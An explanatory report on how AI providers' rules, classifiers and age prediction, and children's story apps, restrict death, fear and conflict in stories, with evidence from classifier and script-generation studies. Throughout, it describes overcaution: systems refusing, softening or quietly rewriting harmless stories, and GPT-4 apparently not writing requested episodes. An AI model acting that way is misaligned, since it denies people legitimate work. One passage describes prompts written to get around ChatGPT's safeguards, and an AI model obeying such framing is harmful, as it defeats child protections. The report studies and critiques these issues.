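# AI child-safety rules and the evidence on death, fear and conflict in children's stories

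## What is being compared, and how does an AI system restrict a story?

Generative AI systems, which produce text or pictures on request, now write stories for children, and the companies that run them limit what those stories may contain. A seven-year-old whose dog has died might ask for a story in which a dog dies. The system might write it, decline and suggest talking to a parent, or write about a dog who falls ill and gets better. Rules and software that the child never sees determine which of these happens. Whether the result is good for the child is a separate question, which psychologists have studied mostly with books and films.

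The request is ordinary. A pet's death is the first real loss for many children, according to *Death of Pets* (2017), a fact sheet for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP). The academy advises honesty because vague or inaccurate explanations can leave a child anxious, confused and mistrustful, and it recommends picture books on the subject, including Judith Viorst's *The Tenth Good Thing About Barney*. In *When a Pet Dies*, the paediatrician Dipesh Navsaria acknowledges that parents naturally want to spare a child sadness, but argues that feeling it helps the child learn to cope. Both sources give clinical advice about conversations at home, so neither settles what an AI system should write, but they make it hard to treat the request as a warning sign in itself.

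The term "difficult themes" covers death, grief, fear, cruelty, violence, war, family breakdown and serious conflict when a story is about them.

### A theme and its treatment

Stories in which a dog dies can handle the death differently in at least three ways. A story may describe the injuries in detail or report the death in a sentence. It may offer consolation, for example by having the family bury the dog and talk about what they loved in him, or it may stop at the loss. It may also contain instructions. A villain who poisons a dog is a stock figure, but some stories might give the poison and dose in enough detail for a reader to copy. A rule against "death" excludes all of these stories, whereas a rule against graphic content excludes only those that describe the injuries in detail, and a rule against instructions excludes only those with a method the reader could copy.

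Commercial filters make some of these distinctions but not others. According to Microsoft's documentation, the content filter on its Azure AI service rates the severity of violent text as safe, low, medium or high. Fiction that shows violence without glorifying it is rated low, as is a low-key mention of death. Graphic depictions of medium intensity are rated medium, but so are instructions for hurting a person or an animal, so a gory scene and a usable method can carry the same label. Pictures have a different scale, on which a death in a funerary setting is low but the death of an animal is medium, even if the animal dies naturally. An illustrated story about the seven-year-old's dog could therefore pass on its text and fail on its picture, depending on where the developer has set the limit, and neither scale takes into account whether the story offers consolation.

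### Where a restriction can act

The earliest restriction, set before the child sees anything, is the specification, a written statement of how an AI system should behave, including what it may write and for whom. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. It contains hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which an app's developer or user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the model, but the product also includes monitoring, account settings and other components. The company usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that training can lag behind or teach the model something the company did not intend. So a specification that permits the dog story does not guarantee that the child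 will get it, and a refusal is weak evidence that the specification forbids it.

Training turns the text into habits. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. They first put the relevant policy in front of a model along with a request, had the model reason about the policy before answering, and used a second model to filter out unsafe answers. They then removed the policy from the examples and trained on what remained, so that the model learned to apply the policy without having it in view. The examples taught three kinds of reply: a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, graders scored each reply for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model received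 the product as its reward:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Yuan and colleagues developed the method for dangerous information, such as questions about biology or cybersecurity that have both harmless and harmful uses. Invented numbers show how the formula could affect a children's story. If the policy calls for caution about death in children's fiction, the safety grader might give the story the child asked for 0.6. That story does exactly what the child wanted, so *h* is 1 and the reward is 0.6. A version in which the dog recovers is less helpful, perhaps 0.7, but perfectly safe, so its reward is 0.7. A kind refusal that suggests talking to someone might get 0.4. Training would push the model towards the version in which the dog recovers. If the policy instead treated a gentle death as fully acceptable, the requested story would get 1, easily the highest reward. The result depends almost entirely on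 how the policy describes the theme, and a small reduction in the safety score is enough to change the ending.

The dog that recovers is an example of softening, which means producing the story but leaving out its loss, danger or conflict, or resolving it quickly. A softened story can still include the death, if the dog dies in one sentence and a puppy arrives in the next. (AACAP tells parents that it is usually best not to replace a dead pet straight away.) Softening is harder to notice than refusal, because the child still gets a story and may only feel that it was the wrong one. Research on training has been moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards such replies. For fiction, the safer alternative will often be a softer story, so counts of refusals alone probably understate how much a system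 restricts.

Most children's story apps run on a model that another company trained. The app's developer writes instructions that the model receives before the child's words, and these might require every story to end happily or forbid any character's death. If the developer's and user's instructions conflict, a model that uses OpenAI's scheme normally follows the developer's because they have more authority. The same child can therefore get a burial scene from one app and a picnic from another, even when both apps use the same model. To the child, the developer's restriction also looks like softening or a cheerful change of subject.

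The next two restrictions come from classifiers, separate programs that label a text as allowed or not allowed. Microsoft's system runs its classifiers on both the request and the reply. A classifier on the request can use only the child's sentence, and "write a story where a dog dies" reveals the theme but almost nothing about the treatment. Only a classifier on the reply can detect whether the story is graphic or gives instructions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which explains how to use a freely available classifier, makes the same distinction in its sample spam policy, with one label for text that contains spam and another for a user's request for spam. A request for a sales message with ten links gets the second label and not the first.

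The app's developer largely decides what a child sees when a story is blocked. According to Google's *Safety settings*, its service for developers returns an error and withholds the blocked text when a filter stops either the request or the reply. Both cases produce the same error code, so the app may be unable to tell from the code whether a story was generated. The developer can replace the error with a friendly suggestion to try another idea, or leave it as it is. An app that displays words as the model produces them could also show the opening of the story and then stop, because Google's system can send the error while the text is still arriving.

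Classifiers get their standards in two ways. Older classifiers learn from labelled examples, often thousands of them, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that changing the policy then means training the classifier again. Newer ones work from a written policy, which a developer can edit in an afternoon. OpenAI recommends that the policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples close to the line, some on each side. A policy for the dog story would include a gentle death labelled as allowed and a gory one labelled as a violation. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", because they cause false alarms, and reports from early testing that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), around a page, work best. To follow this advice, a developer would have to turn a judgement such as "death is usually fine if the story is gentle and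 the reader is old enough" into a much blunter rule, although OpenAI also suggests passing ambiguous cases to a person.

Finally, the system's estimate of the user's age can change how all the other restrictions apply. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth. ChatGPT also considers how old the account is, when its owner is active and what general topics come up, among other signals. It uses these to predict whether the user is under 18, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the prediction is imperfect. When the company is unsure, it applies the more protective version, as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains. The user may get an email about the change but notice little in the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes an account setting that makes some replies more cautious without creating a separate mode.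 Changing this setting may affect only new conversations, so the same request could get different answers in an old chat and a new one.

OpenAI's published rules for minors apply to users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), so they don't cover a seven-year-old. If the child is using a parent's account, or the parent is typing, the account's history suggests an adult user.

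### Overblocking and underblocking

A restriction can fail by overblocking or underblocking. Overblocking is refusing, removing or rewriting a story that would not have harmed the child who was going to read it. This includes softening a harmless story, even though the child still receives a version of it. Underblocking is letting through a story or reply that harms the child.

For any given classifier, reducing one type of error usually increases the other. The classifier scores each text for how likely it is to break the policy, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold the developer picks. Google lets developers choose "block few", "block some" or "block most". Lowering the threshold blocks more texts with middling scores. Some of these are harmful, but some are also harmless unless the classifier separates the two perfectly in that range.

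To stop a few more harmful stories, a system may have to block many more harmless ones. Suppose children request 1,000 stories, of which 20 are harmful. A loose threshold blocks 12 of the harmful stories and 10 of the 980 harmless ones. A strict threshold blocks 18 of the harmful stories and 150 of the harmless ones. Underblocking falls from eight stories to two, but overblocking rises from 10 to 150, so about nine in ten of the blocked stories are harmless. Many people would accept this if the six extra harmful stories contained methods of self-harm, but few would if they were merely a bit too sad.

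Google blocks text based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on its severity, which a parent might assume the score measures. In the company's own example, "The robot punched me" might score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might well find the second sentence worse. A stricter setting therefore blocks more doubtful cases, which are not necessarily the more frightening ones.

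Stacking restrictions has a similar effect to lowering a threshold. If three separate checks each stop 5% of harmless stories, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless stories fail at least one check. Companies stack checks because this catches more harmful stories. With the same independence, if each check misses 30% of harmful stories, fewer than 3% get past all three. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same words, so both effects are likely to be smaller.

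A better classifier or more information about the reader can reduce both errors at once. But greater accuracy won't fix an overly strict policy. The US National Academies' *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet* describes a good filter as one that carries out a particular policy accurately. If the policy forbids every death in a story for a child, a perfect filter will stop the dog story every time, and its developers will find no error in their tests. Engineering can't determine what the policy should be, either. The National Academies' *Approaches to Protection from Inappropriate Material* points out that the decision that some material is inappropriate for children starts with a human judgement. The word "inappropriate" also has no clear definition.

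### Which children?

"Children" is also a vague term. For stories, three age groups are useful: about 3 to 6, when an adult usually reads aloud and can stop; about 7 to 12, when many children read alone and can type a request themselves; and 13 to 17, when some services let them hold their own accounts. Regulators often use narrower bands. *Age appropriate application*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, uses five (0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17), and *Child development and online behaviour*, from Ofcom, the communications regulator, adopts the same ones. The ICO's guidance concerns personal data, not plots, but its warning that age ranges are an imperfect guide to what an individual child needs or can manage also applies to stories.

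Even the middle group is wide. It includes both seven-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, and AACAP puts a full understanding that death is permanent at about nine. A rule that says only "no frightening content for children" doesn't specify the age it is meant for. If it is applied to everyone under 18, a rule written for a four-year-old overblocks for most teenagers, and one written for a sixteen-year-old underblocks for the four-year-old. Both errors can occur without any change to a filter's threshold. Parents adjust the restrictions as the child grows. The National Academies sketch one such progression, from online spaces made specially for children, to teaching combined with filtering, to open access with a parent monitoring. A system that receives only whether a user is under 18 cannot make these adjustments.

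## What do current AI rules say about death, fear and conflict?

OpenAI's list of higher-risk areas for teenagers includes suicide, graphic content and some kinds of roleplay, in which the AI speaks as a character and the user takes part in the scene. It does not include death, grief or fear. Rules for apps that write stories for younger children can restrict much more of the plot. Dozily's *Safety & Content Guidelines*, for example, exclude fighting, weapons and frightening scenarios. Models don't always follow these published rules.

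### Who gets the teen rules

OpenAI added a set of Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec in December 2025. They include no tier for children under 13, some of whom probably use ChatGPT anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a 2026 survey in which 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot, although that figure mixes nine-year-olds with seventeen-year-olds. (The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for families.)

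When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teen version. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* calls this "the safer route" and promises adults a way to prove their age. The policy makes sense if one mistake is much worse than the other. An adult wrongly given the teen version can get out with a selfie check, but a teenager wrongly given the adult version loses the protections and has little reason to complain.

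Since August 2026, the teen version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. This description does not make clear how sure the system must be that someone is an adult before it stops applying the default.

Age predictions can also change. OpenAI may move an account into ChatGPT for Teens after treating it as an adult's for months, and it then prompts the owner to verify their age. The company announced on 30 October 2026 that the system now keeps checking new signals, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. A novelist whose habits resemble a teenager's could therefore request the same battle scene in February and March and get a more cautious answer the second time.

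The Youth AI Safety Institute found the opposite error. Its testers registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged their age, but the accounts never moved to the teen version. Test accounts may lack the usage patterns that identify a real teenager, so this result can't be used to estimate how often the system misses one. It suggests, however, that stating an age in conversation isn't enough to move an account to the teen version.

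### Graphic violence and violent stories

The Under-18 Principles contain four commitments for ChatGPT: put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals; encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help; treat teenagers like teenagers; and set clear expectations. OpenAI explains that treating them "like teens" means neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. If a fifteen-year-old asks for a bleak story, avoiding condescension is a reason to write it. Safety would override that reason only if the story were unsafe, and the commitments alone don't establish whether a bleak story is unsafe.

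The list of higher-risk areas is more specific. Under it, the model should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and body image, dangerous substances and activities, sexualised or romantic roleplay, requests for secrecy about unsafe behaviour, and anything explicit or graphic. "Graphic" describes how a story treats its subject, so a teenager's story about a dying dog should raise no concern unless it dwells on the injuries. Suicide is listed as a subject, so it calls for extra care however gently a story handles it. The model would therefore treat a story about a friend's suicide more cautiously than one about a grandfather's heart attack, though extra care need not mean refusal.

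OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as they stood in November 2025, apply a similar test to a wider group. They prohibit exposing minors, including children under 13, to "graphic self-harm, sexual, or violent content". Developers who build story apps on OpenAI's models have to follow these policies, but an app for seven-year-olds could comply and still let characters die. The policies also prohibit "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could mean roleplay by a child or roleplay with a child as a character. Under the second interpretation, a scene in which a witch threatens Hansel might be prohibited even if an adult is playing.

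ChatGPT's account setting for sensitive content also refers to "graphic violence or gore". OpenAI says teenagers can't turn the setting off while the teen protections apply, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. The other protections stay in place.

The announcement of ChatGPT for Teens is less careful. It lists "violence", without qualification, among the areas where OpenAI has added protections, along with self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities and "explicit sexual or graphic content". This may only be shorthand, since OpenAI bases the protections on the Under-18 Principles and says it wants to preserve teenagers' ability to "learn, create, and explore". But a developer who copied the list into a written policy would be prohibiting violence even as a theme.

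OpenAI has also written policies that developers can copy directly. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six of them in March, each in the form of a prompt for the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier. They cover:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
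- age-restricted goods and services

No policy is specifically about death, grief or fear, and the violence policy has "graphic" in its title. Each developer decides what happens when a story gets a label, so the same label might block a story in one app and send it to a human reviewer in another. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the repository that holds the prompts, includes test cases for each policy and advises developers to run them before releasing a change.

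OpenAI presents the policies as a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. It also warns that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to "overly broad filtering". A developer who used the violence policy unchanged in an app for four-year-olds would filter too little, because the policy targets gore and many scenes that terrify a four-year-old contain none.

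### Violent roleplay

A stricter rule applies to roleplay. According to the updated spec quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model "should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay" for users under 18, even if nothing in it is graphic or explicit. This restricts the teenager's part in the scene, rather than its theme or how graphic it is. A fifteen-year-old can ask for a story in which a knight kills a dragon, but apparently can't play the knight while ChatGPT plays the dragon, even if the fight is bloodless.

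This rule covers a lot of ordinary play. Text adventures and fantasy games like Dungeons & Dragons depend on players describing what they do in a fight. A teenager who takes turns with ChatGPT writing a story about the knight in the third person would seem to stay within the rule, because its wording applies only to first-person roleplay.

OpenAI's other documents describe the restriction differently. The sensitive-content setting covers "sexual, romantic, or violent roleplay", whether or not it is in the first person, and requires only more caution. The policy for developers is called "romantic or violent roleplay" in the announcement and "dangerous or inappropriate roleplay" in the repository. A classifier that followed one of the broader phrases might also block the shared third-person story. Parents have limited ability to make an exception, because switching off the sensitive-content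 setting removes only that safeguard, and the rule in the spec may still apply.

A rule on emotional dependence in the updated under-18 text could also affect stories about death. Under this rule, the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user or imply that it has a body. A bereaved teenager might ask ChatGPT to speak as a grandmother who has died. The request isn't violent or graphic, but a convincing grandmother would have feelings for her grandchild. The rule therefore gives the model a reason to decline, or to write a letter or a scene instead.

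### Does it help to say that it's only a story?

According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI emphasised that these limits also apply to prompts that users frame as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". Fox News reported the same. The aim is to stop people from getting restricted material by saying it is for a novel.

This clause adds nothing to the list of restricted content, though it could look like a rule against difficult fiction. A detailed torture scene stays restricted even if a teenager calls it a chapter, and a funeral scene needs no exception because it was never restricted. The clause changes very little for roleplay, because nearly all roleplay is already fictional. The danger for harmless stories is that a model learns the clause too broadly and treats the word "story" as a sign that someone is trying to get around the rules.

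OpenAI considers whether violent content is fictional when it judges a user's intent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, and describes training ChatGPT to distinguish this from potentially dangerous talk. The distinction has had greater consequences since October. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats for this reason. A teenager who has written forty chapters of a war novel has produced a lot of violent text, which the system has to recognise as fiction.

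The October announcement also limits practical detail. Teenagers will get less information about how weapons and security systems work, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm. A heist story can still include the heist, but may have to leave out a working method for disabling the alarm. ChatGPT will also no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. OpenAI applies this limit "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so it covers adults, including novelists. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and their communities, which is probably what most fiction about such an event needs.

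EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that teenagers can still ask about preventing or de-escalating violence and get help in reaching a trusted adult. OpenAI expected to start introducing the changes within weeks of announcing them.

### The Model Spec after October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the day before it announced these limits, OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance built around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how the model should use context to understand what people want.

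The under-18 text probably survived, though the evidence is indirect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) groups the changes he thought important under sixteen headings, none of which concerns minors. The teen version of ChatGPT certainly continued, since OpenAI made its rules stricter the next day. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised guidance.

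This delay is not the only gap between the rules and ChatGPT's behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay. But it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person, which the updated text was meant to curb, and it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were needed. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI disputed the findings and told the Associated Press that the parental controls may not have been fully active during much of the testing. That objection mainly concerns the findings about alerts to parents and doesn't explain the friendly tone.

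The institute's main findings concern underblocking, so they don't show how often ChatGPT refuses or softens a harmless story. A product can make both kinds of error, so the same teenager might get no help in a crisis and a needlessly gentle ending to a short story.

### Other large companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have different age rules. Anthropic's consumer terms have long required users of its model, Claude, to be at least 18. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts and added Storybook, a feature that writes and illustrates short books. Meta announced in October 2025 that the American PG-13 film rating would guide what its AI tells teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

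Film ratings judge how a subject is treated and how intensely, so Meta's announcement resembles OpenAI's approach to graphic content. Withdrawing the characters restricts a format, as OpenAI's roleplay rule does, but goes further because teenagers then can't have even a peaceful conversation with them. Character.AI, whose whole service consists of such characters, gives under-18s a model designed to show them less "sensitive or suggestive content", according to the terms that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded.

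Claude's users must be at least 18, so when a parent asks for a bedtime story, the user is the parent and not the child who hears the story. Rules that depend on the account holder's age don't apply to that child. Claude has to work out from the request that the story is for a four-year-old, as ChatGPT does when a parent uses an adult account.

### Children's story apps

Dozily, which writes stories for children aged 2 to 12, promises "No fighting, weapons, or frightening scenarios" in its guidelines, under the heading "Violence or scary content". The rule bans these themes however gently a story handles them. It might exclude a snowball fight, or a wolf who frightens someone before turning out to be friendly.

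Dozily applies the same exclusions to all four of its age groups, which differ in vocabulary, complexity and subject matter. Children aged 9 to 12 can have "cultural and historical themes", but a story about Vikings or the Second World War would have to leave out a lot. Dozily also promises stories that help children "understand and express feelings". Those feelings include fear, and it is hard to write about a girl who is afraid of the dark without showing her in the dark.

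Dozily's guidelines don't list death as something to include or exclude. A story about a dog that dies in its sleep involves no fighting or weapons, but a cautious model could easily classify it as a "frightening scenario" or "mature content", both of which Dozily excludes. The rule on dangerous activities is narrower. It excludes only the "encouragement of unsafe behaviors", so a boy could presumably climb onto a roof if the story made clear that he shouldn't have. A similar rule on fear would exclude stories that leave a child frightened but allow those in which a character is briefly frightened.

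Dozily cites "current research in child development and psychology" as evidence for its rules but doesn't name a study. It describes an advisory team of child psychologists, education specialists and others but doesn't name them either. It also claims that its algorithms scan every story "before generation", but at that stage they can scan only the request. Later checks cover the story itself, and parents can read it before the child does.

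StoryBee, for ages 3 to 12, is more flexible. It rejects some requests before they reach the model, but allows certain sensitive topics with additional safeguards because, the company says, "they can be powerful story themes". It also tries to judge the intent of a request, not only its words. In the company's example, StoryBee accepts a story about a dragon but handles a request for a scary monster differently.

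The app then scores each part of a story against the child's age for violence, intensity of conflict, emotional complexity and vocabulary. If a story fails, the system generates it again, and after several failures it rejects the story. This is a reasonable way to fit a story to a reader, and it avoids Dozily's problem of applying one rule to toddlers and twelve-year-olds. But it is also likely to soften stories. For example, if the first two versions of the dog story score as too sad for a seven-year-old, the child might get a third in which the dog's death takes up one sentence. StoryBee would not have blocked anything, but the child would not know that there were two sadder versions.

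StoryBee sounds stricter in its advice for teachers on choosing an AI tool. It states that a safe tool keeps "scary endings", mature topics and difficult words from students, and that this filtering should be on by default. The advice covers classroom tools in general, so it isn't quite a rule for StoryBee's own stories, although the company recommends its app in the same article. The two positions are compatible if stories may include sensitive topics as long as they end reassuringly. Under such a rule, a child in a story could get lost in the woods but would have to get home, and a story that ends at a dog's grave might not be allowed.

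StoryBee also advertises filters that let parents block themes they don't want, which leaves part of the decision to someone who knows the child. Parents can use the filters to make the app stricter, but it isn't clear that they can use them to ask for a sadder ending than the app's scoring permits.

### Themes, treatment and age

OpenAI's rules mostly support the impression that large AI companies restrict graphic treatment and roleplay, while apps for young children restrict themes. But OpenAI also asks for extra care with suicide as a subject, and StoryBee allows some sensitive topics that a stricter app would exclude. Two apps are too few to represent a market in which anyone can build a story generator on someone else's model.

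The age of the audience may explain the differences between these rules better than the type of company does. OpenAI's rules are for teenagers, and Dozily's and StoryBee's are for children of 12 and under. A large company writing rules for four-year-olds might also exclude frightening scenes. But age can't explain every difference, because Dozily and StoryBee serve almost the same ages and have different rules. None of the documents that set out or announce these companies' rules cites a study of how children respond to difficult fiction.

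| Provider and rules | Age group | What the rules restrict | Theme or treatment? | Exceptions for fiction or education | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Under-18 Principles | 13 to 17, and users of uncertain age | First-person violent roleplay; extra care with graphic content, suicide and other areas | Mostly treatment and format; suicide as a theme | Fictional or educational framing does not lift the limits | Developmental science in general terms; outside experts previewed the principles |
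| OpenAI, teen policies for developers | Teenagers using other companies' apps | Graphic violence, violent roleplay, dangerous activities and three other areas | Mostly treatment and format | Developers can adapt the policies | A review of research on teenagers' development, with no study named |
| Dozily | 2 to 12 | Fighting, weapons, frightening scenarios, mature content | Theme | None stated | "Current research", with no study named |
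| StoryBee | 3 to 12 | Some requests outright; stories that score as too intense for the child's age | Both | Some sensitive topics allowed with extra safeguards | No study named |

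## How do AI systems treat stories with difficult themes in practice?

Companies publish their rules more readily than figures on how those rules affect stories, so most of the evidence on practice comes from academic tests. Several of these tests used systems that have since been replaced. Some of the classifiers tested flagged a great deal of ordinary fiction. Models that write stories are harder to judge because recent ones hardly ever refuse a request for ordinary fiction but tend to give it a tidy ending.

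### Fairy tales and a child-safety classifier

*PG-STORY* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset and a classifier for stories aimed at children under 10. Its policy has five categories: profanity, sex, substance use, discrimination, and "Violence & Scariness". The last covers violent or risky activities, references to weapons, antisocial or self-harming behaviour, and intensely frightening situations. It has no test for graphic detail, so it restricts themes in much the same way as Dozily's guidelines. *Peter and the Wolf* would presumably fall under it because the hunters carry guns.

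The researchers took passages from everyday short stories, plot summaries and two collections of fairy tales, one by the Brothers Grimm. They cut the longer texts into excerpts of about five sentences. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether each passage was safe for children under 10. For the Grimm excerpts, the workers gave 560 "safe" judgements, 445 "unsafe" and 25 "unsure". They chose violence and scariness as a reason 370 times, more than three times as often as any other category.

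The researchers wanted enough unsafe passages to learn from, so they used their classifier's scores to select the excerpts. A random sample would probably have contained fewer frightening passages, so these figures don't show that the workers would consider 43% of Grimm unsafe.

The workers also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

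κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers averaged only 0.26. If two raters each called 55% of passages safe and 45% unsafe, they would agree on 50.5% by chance (0.55² + 0.45²). A kappa of 0.26 would mean they agreed on about 63% and disagreed on more than a third.

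The question may have caused some of this disagreement. "Under 10" covers a wide range of ages, so a worker who imagined a three-year-old and one who imagined a nine-year-old could both have given sensible answers and still disagreed. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that asking about all children under 10 errs on the side of caution, and that ideas of what is safe vary between cultures.

The researchers first trained the classifier on text from Reddit, Twitter, Wikipedia and YouTube, which is very different from fairy tales. They added examples by searching the text for about 1,690 words that they had sorted into their categories, which increased the number of examples of violence and scariness from 2,648 to 27,390. About nine in ten examples in this category were therefore included because they contained a listed word, although the researchers later refined the classifier with the workers'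 labels.

In June 2023, they also tried it on stories by ChatGPT, and it flagged 52% of them. The researchers had written the 85 prompts for this test to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, so the 52% can't be applied to ordinary requests. Each prompt told ChatGPT that it wrote, for example, "dark" and "nasty" or "savage" and "inhuman" stories, and then asked for a short story for kids.

The classifier flagged a story about a robot that crushes stars with its fists at night and becomes gentle again at dawn. It passed one in which villagers with torches and pitchforks drive a kind witch from her home, leaving her "forever misunderstood and alone". Many parents would probably expect the second story to upset a child more. A filter that responds mainly to violent words can miss sadness and cruelty, so it may both overblock and underblock.

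### Rewriting the dangerous parts

Tsai and colleagues also built a system that rewrote unsafe sentences automatically. A small language model wrote a story from a title and a list of keywords, labelling each sentence as safe or unsafe. When a sentence was labelled unsafe, the system generated it again, using the classifier's score to guide the choice of words.

In one of the successful examples, the rewrite removes the danger and, with it, the reason for the plot. In the original, a construction machine chases a mechanically modified T-rex. In the rewrite, a "construction project deadline" chases him. Blackwell, a character who had left a building and destroyed a shuttle, now leaves the building "to relax".

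Another rewrite did more damage to a plot in which a man goes to Nazi Germany to collaborate on research and Germany is defeated. The system labelled the sentence about working with Hitler as safe, but it labelled the later sentence about Germany's defeat as violent and replaced it with one in which the man becomes "Germany's best friend and collaborator". Few parents would prefer the new version, even though it contains less violence.

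On average, the stories used about 71% of the keywords in their plans before rewriting and about 47% after the more successful rewriting method. Human raters judged that this method made 54.5% of the unsafe stories safe. One of the failures the researchers list closely follows the ending of Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Samuel Whiskers*, in which two kittens grow up to be rat-catchers and hang the rats' tails on a barn door.

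The model was very weak by current standards. A newer one would write a much more fluent replacement, but it might not preserve the plot. An app that regenerates a story until it passes, as StoryBee does, could replace a chase with a deadline.

### From one flagged excerpt to a blocked tale

Even a low rate of flagged excerpts can block a high proportion of stories if one flag is enough to block a whole story. The classifier in *PG-STORY* scored 1,101 excerpts from 115 Grimm tales and put 154 of them, or 14%, in its unsafe range. Unlike the workers' judgements, this figure doesn't come from a sample that favours frightening passages. The tales average about 9.6 excerpts each (1,101 ÷ 115).

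Suppose that an app checks each excerpt and blocks the whole tale if any excerpt gets a flag. If *p* is the chance of a flag and *n* is the number of excerpts, and flags are independent of each other, then:

share of tales blocked = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.86⁹·⁶ ≈ 76%

About three-quarters of the tales would be blocked, even though the classifier accepts 86% of the excerpts.

The true figure is probably lower, because flags tend to cluster. A tale with a murder in one excerpt is likely to have a body, a trial or a punishment in the next, and extra flags on a tale the app has already blocked don't block any more tales. If each blocked tale had three flagged excerpts on average, the 154 flags would cover about 51 tales, or 45% of the collection. In the most extreme case, with every excerpt flagged in some tales and none in the rest, the app would block about 14% of tales. Differences in length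 also lower the figure, because very short tales have few excerpts to flag and very long ones are almost certain to be blocked anyway.

The number of tales an app blocks also depends on how it combines sentence scores. Tsai and colleagues gave each excerpt the average score of its sentences, so an excerpt with one violent sentence and four calm ones might not be flagged. An app that averaged the scores over a whole tale would probably block far fewer tales, but it could also let through one horrifying paragraph in a long and otherwise gentle story. An app that blocked a tale for any unsafe sentence would be stricter than the one in the calculation.

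### Television scripts

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) asked in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* whether ChatGPT could write popular television. They chose 100 of the most-watched shows in the United States and collected up to three synopses for each of the 1,392 first-season episodes. GPT-3.5 wrote 6,618 scripts from these synopses, and GPT-4 wrote 3,309. The researchers then ran the scripts, along with 81 real ones from the same shows, through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and hate.

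The classifier flagged 69% of the real scripts, mostly for violence. It flagged 71% of those for shows rated TV-14, which the US rating system considers unsuitable for children under 14. It also flagged half of those rated TV-PG, the lowest rating in the dataset, which warns that a programme may be inappropriate for younger children. It flagged far fewer of the generated scripts, 18.6% of those from GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those from GPT-4.

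The models' television scripts seem much milder than those written by people, probably in part because they were shorter. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while scripts generated with the chosen prompt averaged 576 words in a pilot test, so a real script had about twenty times as much room to include a fight.

Comparing the generated scripts with their prompts gives better evidence of softening. When GPT-4 worked from long, scene-by-scene episode synopses, the classifier flagged the prompts more often than the resulting scripts. Mahomed and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been writing the episode they asked for. Some replies also included a statement that it could not fulfil the request because of the subject matter.

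In late 2023, ChatGPT sometimes hid text that the classifier had flagged and sometimes left it visible with a warning. Developers who used the model directly received the text either way. The classifier served users in general, so its thresholds don't reflect a judgement about what suits seven-year-olds.

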